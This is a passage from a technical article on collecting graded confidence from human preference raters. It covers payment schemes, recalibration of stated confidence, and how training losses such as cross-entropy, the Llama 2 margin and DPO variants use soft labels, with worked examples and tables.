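*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler payment for raters who rank several responses. A rater earns a point for each pair of responses that another rater put in the same order, and loses a point for each pair in the opposite order. Four responses make six pairs, so two raters who differ only in the order of their middle two responses would each score $5 - 1 = 4$.

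Paying for agreement works here if raters have no reason, before reading, to expect one response to rank above another, and if each rater is more likely to perceive two responses in their true order than in reverse. A rater who prefers A to B should then expect others to prefer A as well. Raters may differ in accuracy, which the earlier proof for single comparisons didn't allow.

If the other raters are honest, a rater who is also honest has at least as good a chance of reaching any given score as with any other strategy. Honesty is therefore the best strategy even for raters who are cautious or who only need to reach a pass mark for a bonus. Under the quadratic rule, by contrast, cautious raters do better by reporting confidence closer to 50% than they really hold.

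Raters could still agree to rank the responses in the order they appear. The developer can prevent this by shuffling the responses for each rater, and Chen and colleagues also suggest rephrasing them. But shuffling doesn't hide length, so raters could agree to favor the longest response. The paper describes this kind of problem as its largest limitation and gives the example of reviewers who rank papers by the authors' institutions rather than by quality.

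The researchers tested the payment on simulated rankings and on the sushi data, again without paying anyone. Real sushi rankings generally earned more than random ones, and scrambling more of a person's ranking lowered their average payment.

### Which schemes record confidence

| Scheme | What the rater reports | Graded confidence | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second rater's vote | A choice and the expected share of agreement | Yes | Another honest vote |
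| Peer prediction | A choice | No | The developer knows the raters' shared beliefs |
| Bayesian truth serum | A choice and predicted shares | Yes | Shared beliefs and, in the original version, many raters |
| Bonus and penalty | A choice | No | A third response and strong transitivity |
| Agreement between rankings | A ranking or tiers of fixed size | No | Another rater who ranks the same responses |

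Both schemes that collect graded confidence ask raters how many others would agree. Neither rewards a rater for reporting how likely they are to repeat their choice, or how likely an expert is to confirm it. Tiers such as "good", "borderline" and "bad" don't work as grades because the developer fixes how many responses go in each, so raters can't use them to report that all the responses are about equally good.

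None of these experiments paid people to compare responses from language models. Both papers on comparison data cite this task as a motivation, but they tested their payments on sushi and music data and in simulations. Liu and colleagues paid preference raters bonuses, but for answering gold questions correctly. Other researchers have applied the same ideas to language models. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction to evaluate and train them, and *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses a truth-serum score as a training reward. Neither shows how human raters would react to such payments.

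A developer who already collects several votes per comparison could test whether a bonus works at little extra cost. Some raters, chosen at random, would earn a bonus for accurately predicting what share of others agree with them, and the rest would make the same prediction for fixed pay. The developer would score both groups' predictions against the votes of a third group, also on fixed pay, who make no predictions and so have no reason to coordinate. If the bonus works, the raters offered it should predict more accurately than those on fixed pay, without choosing the longer response more often.

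## How can miscalibrated confidence be corrected after collection?

Even with a good question and fair payment, raters who say "90% sure" may be right only 75% of the time. A developer can correct for this by measuring how often raters are right at each stated confidence level and replacing the stated figure with the observed one. This correction, called recalibration, requires some extra votes, but the original raters don't have to do anything differently.

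### Collecting the checks

A recalibration map is a rule that turns stated confidence into corrected confidence. Before fitting one, the developer has to choose a reference judgment that matches what the soft label should mean, such as another rater's vote or an expert's verdict. Asking the same rater again is cheaper than asking an expert, but a map fitted to repeat judgments will probably overestimate how often other people will agree.

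The developer then draws comparisons at random from ordinary work and sends them to other raters, who don't see the first answer. The developer tabulates agreement at each confidence level, fits a map from stated confidence to expected agreement, and tests it on comparisons not used to fit it. If the developer instead asks for second opinions only when a label looks wrong, the map will understate agreement on everything else.

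### Single votes or majority votes

A developer might collect several more votes per comparison and treat the majority as the right answer. This overstates how well confident raters predict other people's individual votes. Suppose 70% of raters prefer response A. A rater who chose A will match another randomly drawn rater 70% of the time, but will match the majority of three raters 78% of the time and the majority of five 84% of the time. A map fitted to five-vote majorities would therefore give this comparison a soft label of 84%, even though only 70% of raters prefer A.

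Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, found this problem when correcting the confidence of image and text classifiers. In one test, on the CIFAR-10H photographs, they divided a network's scores by a single number called the temperature. A temperature above 1 makes the network less confident. The best temperature was 2.03 when they fitted it to majority labels and 3.18 when they fitted it to the full spread of votes. Measured against individual votes, the calibration error was 4.3% with the first temperature and 1.5% with the second.

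Fitting the temperature to one randomly chosen vote per photograph also gave an error of 1.5%. In a test on sentence pairs with 100 votes each, the error was 10.6% when the temperature was fitted to majority labels, 3.2% with the full spread of votes, and 2.8% with single votes. More flexible corrections didn't help when Tao and colleagues fitted them to majority labels.

A developer who wants to predict other raters' votes therefore needs only one extra vote per comparison. Collecting one extra vote on each of 1,000 comparisons is usually more informative than collecting five on each of 200, because votes on the same comparison tend to agree.

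Filtered votes are even less suitable than majorities for fitting a calibration map. The HelpSteer3 filter removed so much disagreement that a map fitted to the released votes would assign near certainty to nearly every "slightly better" rating.

### Three kinds of map

The simplest map replaces each stated confidence level with the agreement rate observed at that level. In the earlier example with 300 judgments, 60%, 75% and 95% became 58%, 66% and 78%. These bin averages require no assumption about the shape of the errors, but they provide no correction for a level that nobody used. With little data, they can also give a higher confidence level a lower corrected value. Raters might agree with the reference on 70 of 100 judgments at 80% confidence, for instance, but on only 66 of 100 at 90%.

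Isotonic regression prevents this by finding the closest rates that never fall as confidence rises. It merges neighboring levels that are in the wrong order and gives them their combined rate, here 68%, until none remain out of order. This is useful for sliders, where raters may use dozens of levels with only a few answers at each.

A logistic map assumes that the correction is a straight line in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that a judgment is right. If $f$ is the stated confidence and $g$ the corrected one, then

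$$\ln\frac{g}{1-g} = a + b\,\ln\frac{f}{1-f}.$$

*Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (Han and Budescu, 2022) reviews the use of this function in forecasting. When $a = 0$, a slope $b$ below 1 moves probabilities toward 50%, and a slope above 1 moves them toward 0% or 100%.

For the 300 judgments, the best fit is $a = 0.21$ and $b = 0.36$. The map shrinks the log-odds difference between stated confidences of 60% and 95% by nearly two thirds, from 2.54 to 0.93. Under the Bradley–Terry model, log-odds are gaps between reward-model scores. The table shows the gaps that a soft label would imply before and after the correction.

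| Stated confidence | Observed agreement | Logistic map | Score gap before | Score gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | No data | 55% | 0 | 0.21 |
| 60% | 58% | 59% | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| 75% | 66% | 65% | 1.10 | 0.61 |
| 85% | No data | 70% | 1.73 | 0.84 |
| 95% | 78% | 78% | 2.94 | 1.28 |
| 99% | No data | 87% | 4.60 | 1.89 |

The logistic map fills in the missing levels, but its figure for 99% is a guess because nobody in the example reported more than 95%. The figure for 50% depends on whether the map includes $a$. Han and Budescu use a version without it, which leaves 50% unchanged. Fitting that version here gives a slope of 0.47 and turns 60%, 75% and 95% into 55%, 63% and 80%. The example's 300 judgments are too few to show which version is better.

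### How many checks a map needs

To estimate an agreement rate near 70% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, a developer needs

$$n = 0.7 \times 0.3 \times \left(\frac{1.96}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 320$$

checked judgments. A scale with four levels therefore needs about 1,300 checks, which is affordable for one map that covers everyone.

Most projects collect too few judgments from each rater to fit a separate map for each one. In HelpSteer3, for example, the average rater made at most about 30 judgments. Even working out whether a rater is careful can take more data than that. Liu and colleagues calculated that, on three of four preference datasets, distinguishing fully careful raters from less careful ones would take between 100 and 500 expert-checked comparisons per rater, even with the best possible test. The number is this high because many of the comparisons were close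 calls.

A logistic map needs less data because it has only two parameters to estimate, but with 300 checks, the slope of 0.36 still has a 95% interval from about 0.12 to 0.60. Quadrupling the checks to 1,200 would halve the interval's width.

The final test on held-out comparisons also needs enough data. If the example's agreement rates are accurate, about 470 held-out judgments would give an 80% chance of showing that the corrected answers have a better Brier score than the raw ones. Showing that they beat a constant answer of 67% would take about 950. The second test matters more, because if the corrected answers can't beat a constant, there is no evidence from the test that the raters' confidence contains any information.

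### Borrowing information across raters

Partial pooling is a compromise between one map for everyone and a separate map for each rater. A hierarchical model assumes that raters' slopes vary around a group average and estimates both the average and the amount of variation. It then moves each rater's slope toward the average, and moves it further when there is less data on that rater. In the simplest version, the weight on the rater's own estimate is

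$$w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2},$$

where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of true slopes across raters and $s$ is the standard error of this rater's estimate.

Suppose the average slope is 0.36, $\tau$ is 0.15, and one rater's own checks give a slope of 0.80. If the rater has 100 checks, spread across the levels as in the example, $s$ is about 0.21 and the pooled slope is 0.51. With 1,000 checks, the pooled slope would be 0.73. A new rater with no checks gets the average slope of 0.36.

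Brandon Turner and colleagues tested this approach in 2014 on 1,401 volunteers' forecasts of 176 geopolitical events. They fitted the corrections on 90% of the events at a time and scored them on the rest. The table shows how much each method improved the Brier score compared with a plain average of the forecasts.

| Method | Improvement |
|---|---|
| Average the forecasts, then recalibrate the average | 21.9% |
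| Recalibrate with one shared map, then average probabilities | 19.7% |
| Recalibrate with one shared map, then average log-odds | 26.7% |
| Recalibrate with partially pooled maps, then average probabilities | 8% |
| Recalibrate with partially pooled maps, then average log-odds | 28.2% |

Correcting each person before combining the answers worked best, provided the researchers averaged log-odds. Individual maps added little, and the shared map gave the better forecast for 131 of the 176 events. The estimates are also imprecise, with an interval of 9% to 35% for the first method alone.

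The volunteers' main error was overestimating how likely events were to happen before a deadline. With log-odds averaging, the shared map turned a forecast of 50% into 33%. Preference raters may have a similar bias toward the response they read last, as the HelpSteer2 labels suggest. If raters state the probability that the second response is better, the constant $a$ in the logistic map can correct this bias. If they state only their confidence in their own choice, the developer needs one map for choices of the first response and another for choices of the second.

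For preference data, a sensible start would be one calibration map shared by all raters, with partial pooling if the checks show that raters or vendors differ substantially. OpenAI used a separate confidence threshold for each rater, which was a cruder individual correction because it only separated labels above the threshold from those below it.

### Combining several raters' confidence

When several raters report confidence on the same comparison, the best way to combine their answers depends on what the soft label should mean. Suppose three raters each say response A has a 70% chance of being better. If they mean that 70% of people prefer A, and they are right, the label should be 70% no matter how many raters report it.

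The combined confidence can be different when raters judge which of two programs is correct. If three raters are each 70% confident based on independent evidence, such as different tests they ran, their log-odds add under Bayes' rule. Starting from even odds, the total is $3 \times 0.847 \approx 2.54$, or 93%. If all three ran the same test, the second and third reports add no information, and the combined confidence stays at 70%.

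Extremizing means moving a combined probability further from 50%. One way is to multiply the average log-odds by a factor, which would be 3 for the raters with independent evidence and 1 for those who ran the same test. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) shows that the best amount of extremizing depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps.

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014) gives a separate reason to extremize averages. If the right answer is 98%, a careless forecaster might report 78% but can't report 118%, so random errors pull the average toward 50%. They don't have this effect on the median or, arguably, on the average of log-odds. Han and Budescu add that forecasters also give less extreme forecasts when they feel they are missing information, and that groups of experts need less extremizing than other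 groups.

Most of this evidence comes from forecasting, where people may read different news. Preference raters all read the same two responses, so their information overlaps more and they are more likely to share a mistake. If raters give an average of 70% to a fluent but false response, extremizing by a factor of 2 raises this to 84% and worsens the Brier score from 0.49 to 0.71. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) examines when it is better to move the average toward 50% instead. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* objects that the factor is another number to choose. A developer can estimate the factor by putting the average log-odds into the logistic map and fitting the slope to further votes.

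Recalibrating raters' reports before averaging them limits how much one overconfident rater can affect the result. Suppose three raters report 60%, 70% and 99%. Averaging the probabilities gives 76%, but averaging the log-odds gives 88%, because the 99% report has so much influence. If the reports are first recalibrated with the logistic map from the 300-judgment example, the two averages are 69% and 72%.

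*Capturing expert uncertainty*, a study of volcanic earthquakes, adjusts confidence without collecting more votes. It averages the experts' scores for each type of earthquake, treats the average as log-odds, and multiplies it by a measure of how reliably the experts agreed, which moves labels toward neutral where agreement was poor. This is a reasonable way to express doubt, but it doesn't ensure that labels of 80% are right 80% of the time.

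### Using only the order of a rater's answers

If a rater's numbers are unreliable, a developer can ignore their size and use only their order. Nguyen tested this with Hamed Valizadegan and Milos Hauskrecht in *Efficient Learning with Soft Label Information and Multiple Annotators* (2014). Three clinical pharmacists each reviewed 377 patient cases for the risk of a dangerous immune reaction to heparin, a blood thinner. They scored the risk from 0 to 100 and said whether they strongly or weakly agreed or disagreed with an alert for each patient.

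Nguyen trained a separate set of models on each expert's answers and tested how well they predicted whether that expert would agree with an alert. Nguyen trained one model to match the exact risk scores, and others to learn from the expert's yes-or-no answers and rank higher-scoring cases above lower-scoring ones.

| Training information | Result compared with yes-or-no answers alone |
|---|---|
| Exact scores | Worse for all three experts |
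| Yes-or-no answers and the order of the scores | Better for two experts, about the same for the third |
| Yes-or-no answers and the order of the four categories | Better for all three experts |

Nguyen attributes the failure of the exact-score model to inconsistent scores. The third expert gave an average score of 48 when agreeing with an alert and 39 when disagreeing, and the two sets of scores overlapped a lot. This expert's scores didn't help even when used only as an ordering. The four simple categories still helped, although the experts rarely chose "strongly agree". Most of the extra information came from separating strong from weak disagreement.

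The comparison is not entirely fair to the exact scores, because the model that used them wasn't also given the yes-or-no labels. In simulations, matching the exact scores worked better than using yes-or-no labels alone when the scores contained little noise, but worse when the noise was strong.

A recalibration map that always rises with confidence leaves each rater's confidence ranking of their answers unchanged. A developer who uses only that ranking therefore doesn't need a map or the votes to fit one. But the ranking doesn't show whether a rater's most confident judgments are right 70% or 95% of the time, or how one rater's "80% sure" compares with another's. Recalibration helps with both problems, but it can't fix the ranking if a rater is more confident about the comparisons they tend to get wrong.

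### When a map stops working

A map can fail when the developer collects a new kind of prompt. In the general-knowledge studies that Juslin and colleagues compared, people were less accurate on questions that weren't randomly drawn than on those that were, but just as confident. A map fitted to the randomly drawn questions would have left stated confidence almost unchanged, so it would have been about 8 points too high on the other questions. When prompts change, the developer could keep the old slope and use about 320 new checks to adjust the constant $a$. This assumes that the new prompts changed the overall level of agreement but not how well confidence distinguishes clear comparisons from doubtful ones.

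Raters may also start using the scale differently. New instructions or a new bonus could move reports toward 50%, as the payment details did in the experiments by Danz and colleagues. The old map would shrink reports that had already moved toward 50%. Raters who learn that the developer lowers "95%" might start reporting 99% instead. To catch such changes, the developer could keep sending a small random share of comparisons to a second rater. At 20,000 comparisons a week, a 2% sample would provide 400 checks.

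A map can also be right overall but wrong for every group of raters. Suppose half of the "95% sure" judgments in the 300-judgment example came from one vendor, whose raters were right 90% of the time, and half from another, whose raters were right 66% of the time. The shared map would turn all of them into 78%, which is 12 points too low for the first vendor and 12 points too high for the second. A difference this large is easy to find, but having an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference requires about 270 checks per vendor at that confidence level.

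Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, measured group differences in the predictions of models trained on human judgments. One of their datasets was HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of about 169,000 comparisons, which they grouped by the human values involved. For each group, they plotted observed preferences against predicted probabilities (not log-odds) and calculated the slope of the line, which should be 1.

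| Model | Average slope | Standard deviation across groups | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 1.13 | 0.15 | 61% |
| Separate output for each value group | 0.96 | 0.07 | 63% |
| Parappan and Henao's method | 1.00 | 0.06 | 64% |

Their method gives the model information about the value group and divides the score gap by a temperature learned for each group. The temperature plays the same role as the noise term $q$ in the formula by Khorasani and colleagues, but varies by group instead of by prompt. Giving each group its own output alone removed most of the variation between groups.

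These results concern models' probabilities, not raters' stated confidence, but a recalibration map can have the same problem. Group corrections also need enough data from every group. When Parappan and Henao trained a model using one way of grouping value judgments and tested it on another, it was well calibrated for groups with plenty of examples but not for groups with very few. A random sample of checks will contain few judgments from a small group of raters, so the developer would have to check a larger share of that group's work. When fitting the shared map, the developer would then have to weight the results to match the group's true size.

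## How do training losses use graded labels?

Training adjusts a model's scores to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the scores fit the labels. To use grades in a loss, researchers have tried converting labels such as "much better" into a probability, a gap between two scores, a weight, a reduction in that gap, or a place in an ordered list of categories. An overconfident rater harms training differently in each case.

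All of these losses modify the one for a hard label. Let $\Delta$ be the score of response A minus the score of response B. If the rater picked A, the Bradley–Terry loss is $-\ln\sigma(\Delta)$, which falls as the gap widens. Its slope measures how strongly a training step pushes the gap upward:

$$\text{push} = -\frac{dL}{d\Delta} = 1-\sigma(\Delta).$$

The push weakens as the gap grows but never reaches zero.

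### A probability: cross-entropy with soft labels

Suppose the developer reads "much better" as a probability $p$ that A is the better response. The cross-entropy loss combines the hard-label loss for A and the hard-label loss for B in those proportions:

$$L = -p\ln\sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\ln\sigma(-\Delta).$$

The two parts push in opposite directions, and the total is

$$p\,\bigl(1-\sigma(\Delta)\bigr) - (1-p)\,\sigma(\Delta) = p-\sigma(\Delta).$$

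Training therefore widens the gap while the model's probability is below the label and narrows it when the probability is above the label. The push is zero when $\sigma(\Delta)=p$, which means

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The right-hand side is the log-odds of the label. A label of 95% gives a gap of 2.94, while the 78% agreement in the earlier example gives 1.27. Errors near the top of the scale change the gap most, because log-odds rise steeply there. Raising a label from 95% to 99% adds 1.65 to the gap, while raising it from 50% to 54% adds 0.16.

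In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give an example of how a developer might convert four levels of preference strength into probabilities of 95%, 85%, 75% and 65%. They credit the method to Tom Gunter and colleagues at Apple. The table compares the resulting gaps with those implied by the accuracy of Meta's reward models at each level.

| Label | Assigned probability | Resulting gap | Meta, helpfulness | Meta, safety |
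|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 95% | 2.94 | 1.43 | 2.81 |
| Better | 85% | 1.73 | 0.73 | 1.17 |
| Slightly better | 75% | 1.10 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Negligibly better | 65% | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.21 |

The assigned probabilities would be far too high for helpfulness if judged by Meta's reward models, with every gap at least twice the one in Meta's data. For safety, only the top level's probability would be about right.

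### A score gap: the Llama 2 margin

*Llama 2* instead treats the grade as a difference in score. It subtracts a margin $m$, which is larger for stronger labels, from the gap:

$$L = -\ln\sigma(\Delta - m).$$

Meta tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for its four levels, and a smaller set of 1, ⅔, ⅓ and 0. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes using the difference between scores as the margin when raters score each response separately. If the chosen response scored 5 and the rejected one scored 2, the margin is 3.

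Training keeps widening the gap after it reaches the margin. With a margin of 3, a gap of 3 still receives a push of 0.5, the same as a gap of zero under a hard label. The margin shifts the whole curve, so every gap has to be 3 points wider to receive the same push as it would without the margin.

Wang and colleagues criticize the margin for penalizing correct predictions. If the rater said "much better" and the model already favors the right response by 1 point, the loss is 2.13. The loss is the same if the rater said "slightly better" and the model favors the wrong response by 1 point, because both gaps fall 2 points short of their margins. Wang and colleagues worry that such high losses could move the model away from predictions it already gets right. But the loss on the first comparison still pushes the model toward the right response, so any harm would have to come indirectly, through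 changes that make the model worse at other comparisons.

A fixed margin also assumes that "much better" means 3 points on a scale that the reward model learns during training. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) avoids this by using labels that record which of two comparisons shows the stronger preference. The reward gap in the weaker comparison serves as the margin for the stronger one. Training treats that margin as a constant, because the model could otherwise lower its loss by reversing the weaker preference.

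### A weight: scaled Bradley–Terry

Wang and colleagues moved the grade outside the logarithm:

$$L = -m\ln\sigma(\Delta).$$

If the loss weights graded labels by 3, 2 and 1, a "much better" label has the same effect as three copies of a "slightly better" one. The weighting doesn't set a target for the gap between the two responses' scores. A strong label only gives its comparison more influence when the model can't fit every label at once.

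Weights make no difference if everyone who judges a comparison uses the same grade, but they can change the winner if the grades differ. Suppose 60% of raters call A slightly better and 40% call B much better. A hard-label loss is lowest when A scores 0.41 above B. Weighting the slight preferences by 1 and the strong ones by 3 gives A a total of 0.6 and B a total of 1.2, so the loss is lowest when B scores 0.69 above A. This resembles the example from Alós-Ferrer and colleagues in which the response that wins the vote is worse on average. A developer might want strong preferences to count for more, but the resulting scores no longer predict how people vote.

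The weights also give more influence to raters who use strong words. A rater who calls every winner "much better" counts three times as much as one who calls every winner "slightly better", even if both pick the same winners. HelpSteer3's two vendors supplied labels with very different typical strengths, so this loss would give one vendor's comparisons more weight for reasons that may be unrelated to the responses.

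Wang and colleagues argue that the weighting should make training more robust, since raters make more mistakes when the difference is slight. This requires stronger labels to be more reliable than weaker ones, but "much better" doesn't have to be exactly three times as reliable, so the requirement is less strict than the one for soft labels.

### A discount: geometric averaging in DPO

In DPO, the gap $\Delta$ comes from the language model's own probabilities:

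$$\Delta = \beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)} - \ln\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\right],$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the fixed reference copy, and $\beta$ is a number that the developer chooses. Substituting this gap into the cross-entropy loss gives a method called conservative DPO. With $\beta = 0.1$, a label of 95% moves the bracketed difference to 29, while a label of 78% moves it to 13.

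*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) uses the label differently. It replaces the winner's probability with the weighted geometric average $\pi(A)^p\,\pi(B)^{1-p}$ and the loser's with $\pi(A)^{1-p}\,\pi(B)^p$. In logarithms, the winner becomes $p\ln\pi(A)+(1-p)\ln\pi(B)$, and subtracting the loser leaves

$$(2p-1)\,\bigl[\ln\pi(A)-\ln\pi(B)\bigr].$$

The same happens to the reference probabilities, so the loss is

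$$L = -\ln\sigma\bigl((2p-1)\Delta\bigr).$$

A label of 95% multiplies the gap between the two scores by 0.9, and a label of 55% multiplies it by 0.1. A label of 50% removes the comparison from training, whereas cross-entropy would pull the two scores together. For any label above 50%, training keeps pushing the scores apart however wide the gap becomes, so it doesn't fit the model's predicted probability to the label.

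The geometric averaging formula has the same form as the one in which Khorasani and colleagues divide the gap by the noise $q$, with $q = 1/(2p-1)$. Geometric averaging therefore treats a weak label as a sign of a noisy comparison rather than a small difference. This would be wrong for two responses that are identical except for a typo, where a weak label would reflect the small difference between them.

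The paper justifies this choice with an example in which a model chooses among 100 actions whose rewards increase linearly. The training data have two peaks, one at low-reward actions. A model trained with cross-entropy reproduces the data accurately but chooses low-reward actions most often. Plain DPO and geometric averaging shift probability towards high-reward actions. The paper concludes that predicting preferences well and generating good text are different goals. However, a developer with accurate scores should be able to get a similar shift by multiplying the scores or lowering $\beta$, without distorting what the labels mean.

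### An ordered category: learned cutpoints

Afsharrad and colleagues don't assign a number to "much better" at all. They assume that a rater perceives the gap with some random error and then reports the range it falls in. Training learns the boundaries between ranges, called cutpoints, along with the scores. If the cutpoints for labels that favor A are $\zeta_1 < \zeta_2 < \zeta_3$, the chance of each label is

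$$P(\text{slightly better}) = \sigma(\zeta_2-\Delta)-\sigma(\zeta_1-\Delta),$$
$$P(\text{better}) = \sigma(\zeta_3-\Delta)-\sigma(\zeta_2-\Delta),$$
$$P(\text{much better}) = 1-\sigma(\zeta_3-\Delta) = \sigma(\Delta-\zeta_3).$$

The loss is the negative log probability of the label the rater gave. Labels for B use the same cutpoints with a minus sign, and the range between $-\zeta_1$ and $\zeta_1$ corresponds to a tie.

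Suppose the cutpoints are 0.3, 1 and 2, and the true gap is 1.27. About 33% of raters would then say that A is much better, 24% that it is better and 16% that it is slightly better. Another 10% would report a tie, and 17% would prefer B. The same true gap can therefore produce every label on the scale.

For "much better", the loss is $-\ln\sigma(\Delta-\zeta_3)$, which is the Llama 2 loss with a margin learned from the data. For a weaker label such as "slightly better", the loss pulls the gap $\Delta$ toward the middle of the label's range, here 0.65. It therefore narrows a gap that is too wide, whereas the Llama 2 loss would keep widening it.

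Learned cutpoints can correct for exaggerated language if all raters exaggerate in the same way. If they all say "much better" whenever the gap exceeds 1, $\zeta_3$ becomes 1 and the scores are unaffected. If two vendors have different habits, each needs its own cutpoints. Afsharrad and colleagues report that their method still works well when labels shift systematically, but in their test each shifted label moved up or down one level at random, so the test doesn't cover raters who all overstate their preferences.

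A second version drops the assumption that labels for A and B use matching cutpoints, which raises the number of cutpoints from three to six. The HelpSteer2 labels suggest that raters tend to call the second response slightly better. Separate cutpoints could account for this tendency if the model receives the two responses in the order raters read them.

When the scores and cutpoints are learned together, multiplying them all by a number above 1 can lower the loss. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that it always does if the model can put every training gap in its correct range. They therefore add a penalty on the size of the cutpoints. The strength of this penalty partly determines how large the gaps are, so a developer can't assume that a gap of 1.27 means 78%.

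Their experiments also used the averaged HelpSteer labels, where a zero means that raters disagreed about which response was better, not that they rated the two equal. These labels only loosely fit a model in which a single rater places the gap between two responses in a range.

Liu and colleagues, who proposed the 75% definition of "slightly better", discuss an older model with a single cutpoint, which allows only a win, a loss or a tie. They reject it because someone has to tune the cutpoint, and because a reward model doesn't need to predict ties. Learning the cutpoints removes the need to tune them. The objection about ties is weaker on a longer scale, where the cutpoints also separate strong preferences from weak ones.

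### One "much better" label under every loss

The table shows each loss when a rater calls A much better. The last column shows the gap at which the two groups' effects on training would cancel out if 78% of raters called A much better and 22% called B much better.

| Loss | What "much better" becomes | Push at a gap of 1 | Push at a gap of 3 | Gap when raters split 78–22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label | A win | 0.27 | 0.05 | 1.27 |
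| Cross-entropy | A probability of 95% | 0.22 | 0.00 | 1.11 |
| Llama 2 margin | A margin of 3 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 3.94 |
| Scaled Bradley–Terry | A weight of 3 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 1.27 |
| Geometric averaging | A gap multiplied by 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 1.41 |
| Learned cutpoints | A gap above 2 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 1.27, once the cutpoints adjust |

The margin has by far the largest effect on the final gap. Under Bradley–Terry, a gap of 3.94 would mean that 98% of raters prefer A, but 22% prefer B. This fits Meta's finding that margins pushed reward scores toward two extremes. The inflation does little harm if a developer only ranks responses to the same prompt. It matters more if the scores are used for reinforcement learning, which *Llama 2* notes can be sensitive to changes in the reward distribution.

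Cross-entropy gives 1.11 here instead of 2.94 because 22% of the labels now favor B, which lowers the average label to $0.78\times0.95+0.22\times0.05$, or about 75%. Whether a soft label of 95% is too high therefore depends on the other labels the model learns from.

### When finer labels reduce noise without changing the target

Soft labels are safe to use if their average across raters equals the share of the population that prefers A, as Liu and colleagues assume. Individual raters' errors then cancel out, so the labels are unbiased.

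Cross-entropy loss is linear in the label, so the average loss over many raters equals the loss at their average label. Any two scales that meet the assumption therefore have the same target, and hard labels, three levels and five levels would all produce the same reward model given unlimited data.

Graded and hard labels have different effects when data are limited. A developer can turn a graded label of 0.75 into a hard label by tossing a weighted coin that shows A 75% of the time. The hard label has the same average but adds noise from the toss. Because of this extra noise, Liu and colleagues could prove that graded labels leave a model no more able to fit noise than hard labels do. Their proof covers any two sets of labels if one is equivalent to the other plus noise of this kind. The result tightens the guarantee on how well the model will do with new data, but it doesn't ensure that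 any particular model will be better.

*Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) compares the two options using classifiers. One trains on the full distribution of raters' votes, and the other draws a new hard label from that distribution on every pass through the data. Both have the same objective on average, but the random draws add variance to the training steps. If a share $p$ of raters prefer A, the draws add a variance of $p(1-p)$ to the gradient with respect to the model's logit for preferring A. This is 0.21 when raters split 70–30 and zero when they are unanimous, so finer labels help most on comparisons that divide raters.

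Liu and colleagues maintain that their assumption is no stricter than the usual one for hard labels. That is true when the labels are votes. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) shows that a single vote is an unbiased, if very noisy, soft label, as is the average of any number of votes. Drawing raters at random is enough to guarantee this. For stated grades, the assumption also requires people's estimates to be right on average, which random sampling can't guarantee.

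### Why overconfident raters break the assumption

Suppose 70% of raters prefer A, and the developer asks each rater what share of others would choose it. Those who prefer A predict 86% on average. Those who prefer B notice A's neat headings and long list of citations, and predict that 66% will choose A. The average prediction is

$$0.7\times 86\% + 0.3\times 66\% = 80\%.$$

The bias is 10 percentage points. Everyone overestimates the appeal of the same features, so asking a thousand more raters would only make the 80% estimate more precise.

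Calibrated raters can break the assumption too. Calibration concerns all the judgments made with the same stated confidence, while unbiasedness concerns all the labels that raters would give to the same comparison. Imagine a batch in which 80% of raters prefer one response in every comparison, but no rater knows whether they are in the majority. The chance that two raters agree is $0.8^2+0.2^2=68\%$, so raters who always report 68% confidence in their choice are perfectly calibrated against one another's votes. On a comparison where the majority prefers A, the average label is then

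$$0.8\times0.68+0.2\times0.32 \approx 61\%,$$

well below the true share of 80%. One label in five already favors B, and softening every label discounts for that disagreement a second time. Raters who always said 95% would give an average label of 77%, which is much closer to the truth.

A label of 68% is right when a model learns about a comparison from only one vote, because that is the chance that another rater will agree, but it is too close to 50% when the model effectively combines many votes. A developer who recalibrates raters' confidence should therefore also check the trained reward model's probabilities against held-out votes. Asking raters to predict the population's preferences reduces this problem, because raters in the minority can report that they expect others to disagree.

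### Trading bias for variance

A biased soft label can still be better than an unbiased hard one when there are few labels. The expected squared error of an average of $n$ independent labels is

$$\text{bias}^2 + \frac{\text{variance}}{n}.$$

In the example with a true share of 70%, hard labels have no bias and a variance of $0.7\times0.3=0.21$. Suppose the predicted shares have a bias of 0.1 and a variance of 0.02 (a standard deviation of about 14 points). The error is then $0.21/n$ for hard labels and $0.01+0.02/n$ for predicted shares.

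| Effective labels | Error with hard labels | Error with soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.210 | 0.030 |
| 5 | 0.042 | 0.014 |
| 19 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| 50 | 0.004 | 0.010 |
| 200 | 0.001 | 0.010 |

Soft labels have the lower error below 19 labels and the higher error above that. More labels reduce the variance in both columns, but the soft labels' error can't fall below 0.01 because the bias doesn't average out. A model trained on soft labels would approach a gap of 1.39 instead of 0.85.

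The crossover depends heavily on the size of the bias $b$:

$$n = \frac{0.21-0.02}{b^2}.$$

Halving the bias to 5 points raises the crossover from 19 labels to 76, and reducing it to 2 points raises the crossover to 475. Reducing shared overconfidence therefore extends the range in which soft labels are useful.

A 70–30 split is fairly close, and two random raters would disagree on it 42% of the time. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) reports that graders' preferences differed on about 20–30% of a random sample of preference data. Hard labels have less variance on clearer comparisons, so soft labels have less to remove. If 90% of raters prefer A, the variance of a hard label is only 0.09, and the crossover comes at 7 labels, given the same soft-label bias and variance.

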